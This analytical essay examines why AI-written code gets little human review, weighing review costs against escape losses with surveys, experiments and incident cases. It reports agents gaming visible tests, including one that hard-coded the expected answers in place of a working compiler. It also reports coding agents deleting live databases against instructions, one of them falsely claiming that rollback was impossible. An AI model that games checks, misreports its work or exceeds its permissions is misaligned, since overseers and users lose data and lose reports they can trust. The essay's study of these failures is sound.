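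Automated checks also lower p, because they remove defects before a person looks. *The End of Code Review* claims that human review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth, because developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it and AI reviewers leave them less and less to find. The claim is plausible for changes whose failure would cost little. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 72% of defects, about the share of known bugs that the best one caught in Yang and colleagues' test. With k = 1 and D = 1, the loss at which human review becomes worthwhile then rises from $2,000 to about $7,100. For a change whose failure would cost $1 million, though, the optimal human review only shortens from 6.2 hours to 4.9. This calculation may be too optimistic about human reviewers, because the defects that an AI misses could be harder than average for people to find.

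The same calculation applies to an AI reviewer. Developers can set how much work some models do before answering, and this setting corresponds to h. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) compares nine combinations of model and effort setting to see where the gains from extra effort level off. It also notes that automated review is worthwhile only if it stops broken changes without rejecting good ones. The simple cost model omits false alarms, so it overstates the value of any reviewer, human or AI, who raises many of them.

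The people who decide how long to read may not be the ones who pay for a missed defect. A reviewer who bears a thousandth of a $1 million loss will treat it as a $1,000 loss and skip the review. The company then faces an expected loss of $50,000, which spending $621 on reading would have cut to $100. From the reviewer's side, this looks the same as the cheap-failure explanation, even though a failure would be expensive for the company.

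Huang and colleagues model this difference by giving the worker and the institution separate losses. They show that a worker who makes no errors of judgment can still delegate more and check less than is good for the institution. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same reasoning to companies and everyone else. In their model, a company's spending on verification shrinks toward the minimum as the liability it actually faces approaches zero. Both results are theoretical, and neither measures how often this happens in software. Huang and colleagues also find that paying workers for verification makes them check in more situations if the employer can observe the effort. This condition is hard to meet in code review, because a reviewer who approves code without comments may have spent an hour reading it or not read it at all.

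A team may also misjudge p or L. If it thinks p is ten times lower than it is, then at L = $1 million and k = 1 it will read for 3.9 hours instead of 6.2. This saves $230 on the review but adds $900 to the expected loss, for a net loss of $670. If it thinks p is ten times higher than it is, it wastes only about $140 overall. Misjudging L by a factor of ten has the same effects, because the model uses only the product of p and L. A team that is unsure of either should therefore lean toward reading too much.

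Lijo tested the effect of too much trust on an AI reviewer. It checked briefs containing nine financial figures, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. In one experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, it looked something up in all 40 briefs and missed no errors. When he gave it a rate of 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The light checking therefore came entirely from a false belief about p, in a task where checking was easy and a missed error lost far more time than a lookup. The experiment used a single model that was told how much time was at stake, so it shows that this can happen but is not direct evidence about people.

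A team has to review many changes to find out whether p is low enough to skip review. Lijo calculates that the number of consecutive error-free checks needed to be 95% confident that an error rate is below a threshold is roughly 3 divided by that threshold. With k = 1 and D = 1, that comes to about 30 clean changes at L = $1,000 and about 30,000 at L = $1 million. The checks also have to be thorough enough to find any defect present. If D is low, a team could review thousands of changes, find no defects, and wrongly conclude that its AI rarely makes mistakes.

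### Where the model fails

The model assumes that defects are accidental. Someone who plants a defect deliberately will put it where reviewers are least likely to look or to understand what they see, which lowers both k and D. The probability p would also depend on the review itself. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), which models contracts for work delegated to language models, notes that a client could save money by verifying only some of the time, but that a contractor who expects little verification may break the terms. If code authors respond to review in this way, reading some low-stakes changes at random could be worthwhile even when reviewers almost never find anything. If a team published a rule that nobody reads changes to page layouts, an attacker would know to put malicious code there.

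The model also treats defects and checks as independent. Two AI reviewers that each miss 28% of defects would together miss about 8% if their misses were independent, but still 28% if they had the same blind spots. In that case, the second review would make people more confident without catching more defects. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can make the share of verified work look stable while errors common to the author and the checker accumulate. If an AI makes the same mistake in a thousand changes, they may all fail in the same week, and a company that could easily survive a thousand separate failures might not survive that. The model would treat the two cases as equally bad because it counts only average losses.

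In the model, L can change while k and D stay fixed, which is often unrealistic. Catalini and colleagues assume that verification costs more when an error takes longer to reveal itself, so in their model a delay leads people to verify less. If the delay is counted as part of L, it is a reason to review more, because the damage grows while nobody knows about the error. Both effects could easily occur at once, since an error that stays hidden for years does more harm and reviewers can't learn from it what they overlooked.

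The model's biggest weakness is probably that it omits the benefits of review unrelated to defects. Agarwal and colleagues list knowledge transfer, onboarding, team awareness and governance among the purposes of review. A crude correction is to subtract the value of these benefits from the hourly cost. If an hour of reading teaches the reviewer something worth $60, its net cost falls from $100 to $40, and the faster team should spend about 13 minutes on its $1,000 change after all. *The End of Code Review* argues in reply that AI agents can write explanations and summaries on request, more reliably than a busy colleague would. It concedes that teams might lose the informal conversations where people pick up unwritten knowledge.

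This subtraction leaves out later effects. Some developers in Agarwal and colleagues' sources worry that people no longer build the understanding that review used to require. Catalini and colleagues expect something similar on a larger scale, because people learn to judge work partly by doing routine versions of it, and AI is taking over the routine versions. If they are right, k depends on how much code a team has read in the past. A team could then skip review for two years on every change where a failure would be cheap, and the formula would justify each decision, but the team would be much slower at finding defects in a later change where a failure could cost a million dollars.

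## How hard AI-written code is to check

The difficulty explanation is right only if AI-written code is hard to check and people leave it unread for that reason. Most of the evidence concerns only whether it is hard to check. A difficulty can slow checking (a low k) or lower the detection ceiling (a low D), and extra hours of reading make up only for slow checking.

### What developers report

Developers say that AI-written code is hard to check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use AI coding agents. More than half (55%) found it difficult to review large changes or changes spread over several files, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, and only 2% said they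 generally had no trouble reviewing it.

This is weak evidence that difficulty causes light review. About half of the same developers (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, so many people seem to find the reading hard and do it anyway. The sample is also odd. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and kept 203 of 583 submissions, rejecting most of the others because people finished suspiciously fast. The answers also have no baseline for comparison, and developers might complain just as much about a colleague's code.

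In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about pull requests from people and from AI systems. About 65% trusted the AI's code less at the outset, and 61% said they needed more evidence before approving it. If they ran out of time while part of a change remained uncertain, 44% said they would typically block the change if it came from an AI, and 19% said they would if it came from a person.

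According to these survey answers, reviewers become stricter when code is hard to check. If difficulty explained light review, they would give up instead. But people may not behave as they say they do in surveys. The GitHub reviewers Yu and colleagues followed approved more agent-written changes and commented less as they gained experience.

### More code than anyone can read

The best-documented difficulty is the volume of AI-written code. The customer-support firm had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Higher volume leaves reviewers less time for each change, though it doesn't by itself make a change slower to check or reduce the number of defects a reviewer could find given enough time.

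Suppose a team receives ten changes a week, each with a 5% chance of a defect whose escape loss is $10,000. With k = 1, D = 1 and review at $100 an hour, the best review lasts 1.6 hours per change and finds 80% of the defects. That takes 16 hours a week. If an AI agent triples the number of changes and the team still has 16 hours for review, each change gets 32 minutes, and review finds about 41% of the defects.

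The reviewers catch more defects than before, about 0.6 a week instead of 0.4, but the number that escape rises from 0.1 a week to nearly 0.9. An extra hour of review would save about $290, so the team ought to buy more hours. If it can't, it should value each hour at $290 and skip reviewing any change with an escape loss below about $5,800. It would skip those reviews even though the code had become no harder to understand.

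Large changes take longer to check. If a change is three times as long and the reviewer reads at the same pace, they cover a third as large a share of it each hour, so k falls to roughly a third of its value. It may fall further, because the reviewer also has to work out how the parts affect each other. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of respondents rated keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding.

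Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This also fits the view that complex code takes longer to check, but it could also mean that developers miss more errors in complex code however long they spend. Telling these explanations apart would require giving the same people more time.

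A team can limit the size of changes to some extent by telling an agent to split a job into smaller pull requests. It has less control over how the codebase develops over time. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain, which would also slow later reviews.

### Code that looks right

People who edit unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or their edit probably won't work. Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that because reviewing doesn't test understanding in this way, a reviewer can approve a change they mistakenly believe they understand. He cites the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they could explain a device such as a sewing machine or a can opener.

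Spinellis also thinks AI mistakes are harder to see than human ones. People make mistakes for many reasons, such as losing concentration or misreading the specification, and a reviewer who thinks differently may notice them. But a language model produces plausible-looking code even when it is wrong. He offers no measurements, and his point about understanding would also apply to a colleague's code.

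*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people find such mistakes. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, and an AI agent wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke a stated requirement but passed the supplied checks. Participants could read and edit the code, question the agent and run their own examples. The instructions warned them that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality.

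They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example from the task description would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would asking the agent to check its own work. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see at once that the balance was not zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got toward a revealing check of this kind:

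| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

(The last row includes two defects that participants fixed without passing through every earlier stage.)

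Almost everyone checked something, but most of the failures came from checking the wrong thing. In 31 of the 71 tasks, nobody tested a risk specific to that task. When people did produce evidence of the defect, they recognised it 30 times out of 35. The defects were therefore easy to see once someone looked in the right place, which suggests that checking is limited more by the time it takes than by people's ability to spot defects.

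The second round supports this reading. By then, participants had seen how their first three solutions turned out. They did extra checks about as often as before but chose them better, and their success rate rose from 28% to 51%, so their first-round rate was not the limit of what they could achieve.

The ceiling may be low for some defects, though. Participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in the hardest task, and we can't tell from the experiment whether a whole afternoon would have helped. The experiment doesn't give a value for k either. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but the longer time includes repairing the defect.

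The 39% is not a good estimate for professional review. Most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers. The seven advanced ones fixed 57% of the defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Everyone was checking code they had asked for, so they were closer to operators than to independent reviewers. The study also didn't compare AI-written code with human-written code.

One participant also said they would check more on a high-stakes task, but that these tasks felt low stakes. So the cheap-failure explanation may account for part of the low score, even though the experiment seems to support the difficulty explanation. The score measures what people find with the effort they choose to make, which may be well below what they could find.

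Attention also seems to fade after success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people faced the latter sequence, so the difference could easily shrink in a larger study, but it resembles the habituation that Yu and colleagues suspected on GitHub.

Reviewers may spend longer on code merely because they believe an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones. Reviewers' eyes rested longer on labelled code, up to 60% longer for the more complex passages. The length of the jumps between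 resting points did not change, and the researchers take this to mean that reviewers did not inspect the labelled code more thoroughly.

If they are right, the label made reviewers spend more time without improving their reviews. But looking longer at a line may also help a reviewer understand it, and Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. They planted faults in the files for their own study, so they could have tested this, but they chose not to measure how many the reviewers found. In Singh and colleagues' larger experiment, labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on whether developers accepted it.

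### Missing reasons and repeated readings

Reviewers of AI-written code often don't know why it was written the way it was. The eye-tracking study suggests that they want to know. Its labels included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. Rahman and colleagues found that 29% of practitioners named unclear ownership as a main reason to pause the review of an AI's pull request, about twice the share who named it for a person's pull request.

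When the reason behind a piece of code is missing, review is usually slower because the reader has to reconstruct it. Sometimes the missing reason also makes a mistake impossible to find from the code alone. For example, if an infusion pump's code limits the dose to 50 milligrams an hour but the pharmacist meant 5, reading the code won't reveal the mistake, because the code is internally consistent. A reader who also has the pharmacist's instructions can find it in about a minute.

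This suggests that attaching the request and any source documents to the pull request would be an easy remedy. An explanation the agent writes afterwards is less useful, because if the agent misread the pharmacist, it will probably explain clearly and confidently why the limit is 50.

Revisions also slow checking. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects. They found that developers repeatedly reviewed the result, corrected the agent or repaired the code by hand, and later had more work to review. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Repeated rounds might be one reason the slowest careful reviews at the customer-support firm took longer after the surge.

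The time spent re-reading depends on how much the agent rewrites. If it replaces the whole change in each of three rounds, a reviewer who reads every version in full spends three hours, only one of them on the final version. In this worst case, k falls to a third of its value, and the escape loss at which review becomes worthwhile rises from $2,000 to $6,000 in the cost model's example. If the agent alters five lines, the reviewer can read just those in a minute, but may miss something they broke elsewhere. Re-reading doesn't change the ceiling for a reviewer patient enough to do it properly.

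### Intentions that nobody wrote down

People never include everything they want in a request to an agent. The web shop's employee would not think to write that the "Pay" button should stay in line. Even a careful person would find other wishes hard to state in advance, such as how much slower a page may become in return for better security, because the choice only arises during design.

Agents often misunderstand what people want. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason (65%) was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. About half (51%) had stepped in because the agent changed more than they asked.

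A reviewer who doesn't know what the change was for can catch almost none of these defects, because the code does exactly what the written request says. The person who made the request may spot the mistake immediately, which is a reason to count the operator as a reviewer. Adding independent reviewers, human or AI, does little to catch such defects unless somebody tells them the purpose of the change.

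Reviewers also can't tell from the code what an agent did while writing it. The agent may have deleted data or opened a password file, and neither would show in the finished change. Agents can ask permission before such actions, but 64% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who reviewed code carefully were not significantly less likely to do this. A permission request is usually much shorter than a pull request, so the amount and difficulty of reading are less convincing explanations for approving one without a close look.

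### How far tests can replace reading

The opposing argument is that software has unusually good substitutes for careful human review. Once developers have written a test, they can rerun it on every later change with almost no effort. Static analysis tools check every line for known kinds of mistake without running the program. AI reviewers also catch many bugs that people miss, as Yang and colleagues' benchmark showed.

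Tests also make hidden defects obvious. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily identified faulty code when it failed a supplied check. They had trouble only with defects the checks did not cover.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) study how much a test suite leaves uncovered. They had AI agents build 30 programs from written specifications. The programs ranged from a 1,500-line reader for a common data format to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. For each program, the agent could see and repeatedly run one set of tests, which tested each feature separately. The researchers withheld a second set, which tested the same features in combination. The specification required the combinations to work, so a correct program would pass both sets.

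Nearly all the agents' programs did very well on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables or group rows, but it failed when a query combined the two, because the agent had written the features as separate pieces that didn't share information.

The gap between the two scores grew with program size. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. It rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. (The figure in the abstract is 28 points, without a note that it describes the worst runs.) The rise from the smallest program to the largest is about 50 points. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over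 25,000.

However, length is only a rough guide, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The agents also built whole programs from scratch, a much bigger job than the typical pull request. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and newer models have since overtaken the ones used in the main runs, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. But developers may give better models larger programs to write.

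Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent earns a good score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They found that deliberate tricks were rare. In the most striking one, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) stored the right answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler, but the automatic search passed over it because it scored only 53% on the visible tests.

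A person who opened that file would probably notice within a minute that it contained no compiler. Reading and testing miss different defects, so a team that stops reading the code because the tests pass loses more than the average defect counts suggest.

The hidden tests exposed all of these failures automatically, without anyone reading the code. The limit was therefore in the particular tests the agent could see, not in testing in general. Better visible tests sometimes narrow the gap. When the researchers added tests of combined features, the gap for one database program fell from 35 points to 9. But for the C compiler it grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent could not satisfy so many conflicting demands at once.

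Someone still has to think of the right tests. Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It had passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs, but it passed only 83% of their hidden tests. Almost all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted faulty programs it should have rejected. The established suite had never tested for this because it contained only valid programs.

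### Flaws that somebody hid

In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write C programs that look innocent but secretly misbehave. A competent programmer can study a winning entry and have no idea whether anything is wrong with it. Pessimists conclude that evaluating code is hard even for experts. They argue that if people can fool one another this way, nobody should assume that checking an AI's code is much easier than writing it.

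Optimists answer that decent engineers would catch most entries with ordinary testing, compiler warnings and an editor that colours the code. They add that if the code has to survive a careful audit, hiding a flaw that causes one specific outcome is much harder than hiding just any flaw. Software companies already employ some careless people and a few hostile ones, and seem to cope. Pessimists reply that ordinary tests and warnings miss many mistakes in C, which is why programmers built specialised tools such as Valgrind to track how a program uses memory while it runs.

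Much of this disagreement arises because the pessimists are judging how well people can check code by reading alone, while the optimists mean reading and testing together. Both could be right about the same entry. Asking people to pick out the underhanded programs from a mixed set, with and without tools, could help settle the disagreement.

Contestants write code to get past a human reader, so reading misses the flaw, though tests often catch it. The agents in SpecBench worked to pass visible tests, so those tests missed the fake compiler, which a reader would have spotted at a glance. A check seems to lose much of its value once the code's author is working against it, whether on purpose or because training and search reward whatever passes. If so, a team should hide some of its checks from the author, which is easy with tests but harder with a company's regular reviewers.

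Formal proof comes closest to removing the ceiling, and some safety-critical projects already use it. A proof can establish that a program meets a mathematical specification in every case, including those nobody thought to test. But someone still has to check that the specification describes what people want. If an AI writes both the specification and the program, the dose limit of 50 could appear in both, and the proof would still succeed.

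Other fields share that problem, and most of them don't have tests or proofs to help with it. The pessimists' fourth premise, that checking is harder elsewhere, is therefore fairly well supported. Their third premise, that people review code lightly because it is hard to check, is less well supported. The evidence of difficulty is strongest for large programs, features that interact and requirements that a reader doesn't know about, and many unread changes probably involve none of these. Gao and colleagues suspected that the newcomers' pull requests that projects merged within hours, without outside comment, were mostly easy jobs. If they were, nobody checked them even though a reviewer could have done each one in a few minutes.

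## How cheap and reversible software failures are

The cheap-failure explanation predicts that nobody will check an easy change if a mistake in it would do little harm. Most software mistakes probably do little harm, but the harm depends on how soon somebody notices them, which the cost model doesn't include.

### The parts of an escape loss

The model treated the escape loss L as a single number. It is more useful here as a sum:

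L = c(t₁ + t₂) + R + U.

Here c is the harm per hour while the faulty version runs, t₁ is the hours until somebody notices, and t₂ is the hours from then until the fault is undone. R is the extra cost of repairing the fault after release instead of during review. U is any permanent loss, such as a patient's health or the secrecy of a leaked password.

Suppose a fault does $200 of harm an hour, a team notices and reverts it after two hours, cleanup costs another $600, and nothing is permanently lost. The escape loss is then 200 × 2 + 600 = $1,000, the same as for the low-stakes change in the model. If the same fault goes unnoticed for six months, or 4,380 hours, the loss is $876,600, even though the revert may still take only five minutes.

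This fault reaches the faster team's $2,000 threshold for review after seven hours, and the slower team's $20,000 threshold after about four days.

So failures like this one do little damage only if somebody notices them soon. The two explanations therefore overlap, because noticing a fault is a kind of checking. A team that merges code unread relies on error counts, canary releases and customer complaints to reveal faults in the running program. If those work, L is low and skipping the review makes sense, but if they don't, L can be very high even though the change is easy to undo. The cheap-failure explanation thus also depends on easy checking, but after release, when people can look at what the program does without reading its code.

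The web shop's crooked button meets this condition. In threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, a developer writes that he often doesn't read AI-written code for the visible parts of a program, as long as the result looks good and works. The infusion pump's wrong dose limit doesn't meet it, because the error may go unnoticed until a patient has had an overdose.

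The formula probably understates the damage from slow noticing, because it holds R fixed. Over six months, other developers build on the faulty code, which also keeps writing records. If the shop has been rounding its invoices wrongly since spring, reverting the code fixes future invoices but not the thousands already sent.

### How quickly teams recover

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) provides figures on ordinary failures. DORA, a research group within Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. It asked how long it generally takes to restore service after a change degrades it and requires a fix, such as a rollback or a patch.

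| Usual time to restore service | Share of respondents | Smallest loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 21.3% | $600 |
| An hour to a day | 35.3% | $800 |
| A day to a week | 28.0% | $5,400 |
| A week to a month | 9.4% | $34,200 |
| One to six months | 4.9% | $146,600 |
| More than six months | 1.0% | $876,600 |

(The last column takes the shortest time in each row and applies the example's $200 an hour and $600 of repair.)

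More than half of the respondents usually recover from a failure within a day, which supports the explanation that AI-written code is lightly reviewed because failures are easy to fix. The median respondent said that between 8% and 16% of changes degrade the service and need a remedy, and 38% of respondents put the figure above 16%. Many teams evidently live with frequent failures, which would be hard if each one were a disaster.

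However, people can only report the failures they know about. Somebody usually notices a degraded service, because it is slow, broken or down. A total that has been slightly wrong since March without anyone noticing doesn't appear in these answers. The survey therefore describes recovery from the more noticeable failures, which are the most likely to be cheap.

Even among those, the average recovery takes much longer than the typical one. Even if every respondent took the shortest time in their row, the average would be about 102 hours, while the median is under a day. The slowest 6% of respondents account for more than three quarters of those hours. At the example's costs, the average loss would be at least $21,000, while the median respondent's would be under $5,400. These averages are rough because each respondent gave one usual time, and a team that takes months to fix something is probably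 not losing $200 an hour throughout.

DORA also found that AI adoption goes together with faster delivery and more instability. It measures instability by the share of deployments that need immediate intervention and the share that are unplanned responses to a production incident. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, explains that DORA added the second measure in 2024 because the first did not rise and fall with DORA's other measures. The finding is evidence about how often defects get out, but it is little evidence about how much harm each one does. It also comes from a survey, and teams in a hurry may both use more AI and break more things. Reverts at the customer-support firm stayed roughly flat as a share of changes.

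Some failures, such as broken builds, waste developers' time but never reach users. CircleCI (2026), which runs automatic builds and tests for other companies, reports that only 70.8% of runs on its customers' main branches succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years. The typical team took 72 minutes to get back to a working build, 13% longer than the year before. The figures come from nearly 28 million runs in September 2025. CircleCI blames AI-generated code, and it sells tools for validating that code. For a broken build, c in the formula is close to the developers' wages for the lost time, and U is zero.

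### Cheap failure as something teams build

Software releases used to be much more dangerous. In the foreword to DORA's report, the researcher Gene Kim recalls that just over a decade ago they involved hundreds of risky manual steps and caused so much disruption that companies released only once a year. Automated testing, automated deployment and monitoring of the live system made releases safer. Escape loss is low largely because teams invested in these practices, so a team that copies the light review without the same investment may have a much higher escape loss.

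Testing, monitoring and rollback also have to keep up with the amount of code. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify changed its capacity for all three as AI increased the number of merged changes. Teams that cannot roll back have to send a repair through the normal release process. About 44% of DORA's respondents said a finished change usually takes more than a week to reach production. Urgent fixes can presumably go out faster, but a fault that takes one line to repair could still run for days.

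Quentin Rousseau argues in *Stop trying to review AI's code faster* (2026) that the next hour of engineering work is better spent on detecting faults in the live system and rolling them back automatically than on reading more code. His company, Rootly, sells software for managing incidents, and AI is the main author of over 80% of its pull requests.

The formula shows why this could be right. Suppose escaped faults take 22 hours to notice and undo, so each costs L = 200 × 22 + 600 = $5,000. A team merges 100 changes a week, 5% of them faulty. With k = 1 and D = 1, reading each change for 55 minutes, the best length of time, would save about $5,800 a week after paying the reviewers. Monitoring that cut the 22 hours to two would lower L to $1,000 and save $20,000 a week before its own costs, because it shortens every failure. Reading the changes would then cost more than it saved.

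Rousseau supports the argument with figures from the software company Intercom, where agents produce 93% of pull requests and 19% get automatic approval with no human reviewer. Downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% while the number of deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by roughly two thirds. But downtime is the easiest kind of failure to notice, and this figure would miss a doubling in silent faults.

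Rousseau's own example also casts doubt on how quickly faults are noticed. While Rootly was moving its feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) to a new provider, an agent flipped the wrong flag in the wrong system. Rousseau says no code review would have caught this, since the code was correct and the tests passed. He takes that as a reason to rely on catching faults after release. Yet the feature stayed silently broken for hours rather than minutes before anyone noticed. Customers lost nothing, because this happened in staging, a test copy of the system. He admits that he can't yet claim the approach works.

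### Whether late repairs cost more

Many software engineers believe that a defect becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. A widely copied chart from 1981 shows the cost rising a hundredfold for large projects before the software is delivered. If the engineers are right, R would be large, and review would be worth more than the $600 in the example.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found surprisingly little data behind the belief that software errors cost more to fix the later they are found. Most of the sources they traced led back to one book, *Software Engineering Economics*, and its related works. One later report cited nine items as studies of the cost of errors, but only one used data from real projects. The others included made-up examples and a pen-and-paper exercise.

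They then tested the belief on 171 projects that ran between 2006 and 2014, including banking systems, web portals and some medical devices. Developers had logged the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed, and their own working time to the minute. Menzies and colleagues divided the time spent on each removal task by the number of defects it dealt with, so their figures include some of the time spent finding each defect as well as the time spent fixing it.

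A defect introduced during coding took a median of 10 minutes to resolve in code review, 13 minutes in system testing and 16 minutes in acceptance testing with users. The slowest tenth of these defects took at least 35 minutes in code review and at least 60 in acceptance testing. The time to resolve mistakes in the requirements rose more, from 13 minutes at the first review to 33 in integration testing. But times varied so much that nearly all the differences, including that one, were statistically insignificant. The exception was a threefold increase in the time to resolve planning mistakes found when developers tested individual parts.

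This is good evidence against a hundredfold increase during development, but weaker evidence about R, because the data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies also reported steep increases before delivery, so a real effect should have appeared. That is a fair answer to those studies, but the cost could still jump at release, when a repair may involve other companies' machines. Menzies and colleagues also mention reports from Toshiba and IBM of defects in large projects costing more than a hundred times as much after delivery as early on, though nobody can now check the underlying data.

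The teams were also unusually careful. They all used a method that includes personal reviews and formal inspections, and they removed 44% of the defects before coding began. The median project lasted about two months, so "late" often meant a few weeks. The results might differ for a large codebase neglected for six months.

More importantly, the study measured developers' effort. If correcting the pump's dose limit took 10 minutes before release and 16 minutes afterwards, the study would record a small increase. Any harm to patients falls under c and U. Failures can be cheap only if repairs are cheap, but with a pump the repair is the smallest concern.

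### Failures that were not cheap

A software fault can cause a large loss even when it is noticed quickly. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new order-routing code to seven servers but missed an eighth, which still contained an old function the firm no longer used. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this function on, so when the market opened, the eighth server began sending unintended orders.

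Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but not what. In one attempt to stop the failure, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse by setting off the old function there as well. The failure cost about $600 million an hour, and although Knight could replace its software, it could not simply hand back the shares it had bought.

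A check might have been easy, since comparing eight servers would not have taken long, but no second technician reviewed the installation. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error before trading began, but the firm had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Even a careful review of the new code could not have revealed that one server lacked it.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to Windows computers running its software. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the software tried to read a 21st input value when it had received only 20, and a fault in the company's checking tool had let the update through. CrowdStrike had not been releasing updates of this kind in stages. If it had started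 with 1% of the 8.5 million machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed every time they started, so they could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Nearly all were working again within about ten days, but repairing them could not undo the flight cancellations. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

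People made both of these mistakes without AI. Coding agents have since caused losses more directly, by acting on live systems. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the company Replit had deleted his app's live database after he had told it to make no changes. According to the agent's messages, a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it restored the data. Rousseau lists a more recent case, in which the company PocketOS lost its database within nine seconds to an agent running in the coding tool Cursor, after a credential mismatch. He describes the case in one sentence and doesn't say whether the company recovered the data.

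Reviewing pull requests would not have prevented either deletion, because the agents acted without opening one. A deletion that takes nine seconds is also over before anyone can notice and stop it. Version control, which people often cite as the reason AI mistakes are easy to undo, keeps no copy of the customers' data, so recovery depends on whether somebody arranged backups that the agent couldn't delete too.

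### What experience teaches about rare losses

A developer's own experience can make failures look cheaper than they are. Suppose 99 out of 100 escaped defects cost $1,000 each, and one goes unnoticed for six months and costs $876,600. The typical loss is $1,000, but the average is about $9,800. The faster team in the model should skip review if it goes by the typical loss, but read each change for about 1.6 hours if it goes by the average.

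Someone who has seen fifty escaped defects still has about a 60% chance of never having seen the expensive kind (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). They will report that, in their experience, bugs cost about $1,000. They may even have caused an expensive one that nobody has noticed yet. Even if only one escaped defect in 876 is of the expensive kind, the average loss is about $2,000, and the faster team should start reading the code.

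This calculation assumes that reviewers find expensive defects as readily as cheap ones, which may not be true. A fault that shows no sign for six months may also look right on the page, like the pump's dose limit. If review would catch only the cheap defects, the team is right to skip it, but it still loses $9,800 per escaped defect on average and needs some other check, such as comparing a sample of invoices with the orders or having a pharmacist read the settings.

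### Who pays for a missed defect

Failures can also be cheap for the company that causes them and expensive for its users. CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the losses from its failure, and Parametrix's loss estimate exceeds CrowdStrike's revenue for the whole previous year. Knight, however, bore most of its own loss, which nearly destroyed it, so it had a strong financial reason to be careful. Misplaced incentives therefore cannot fully explain expensive failures.

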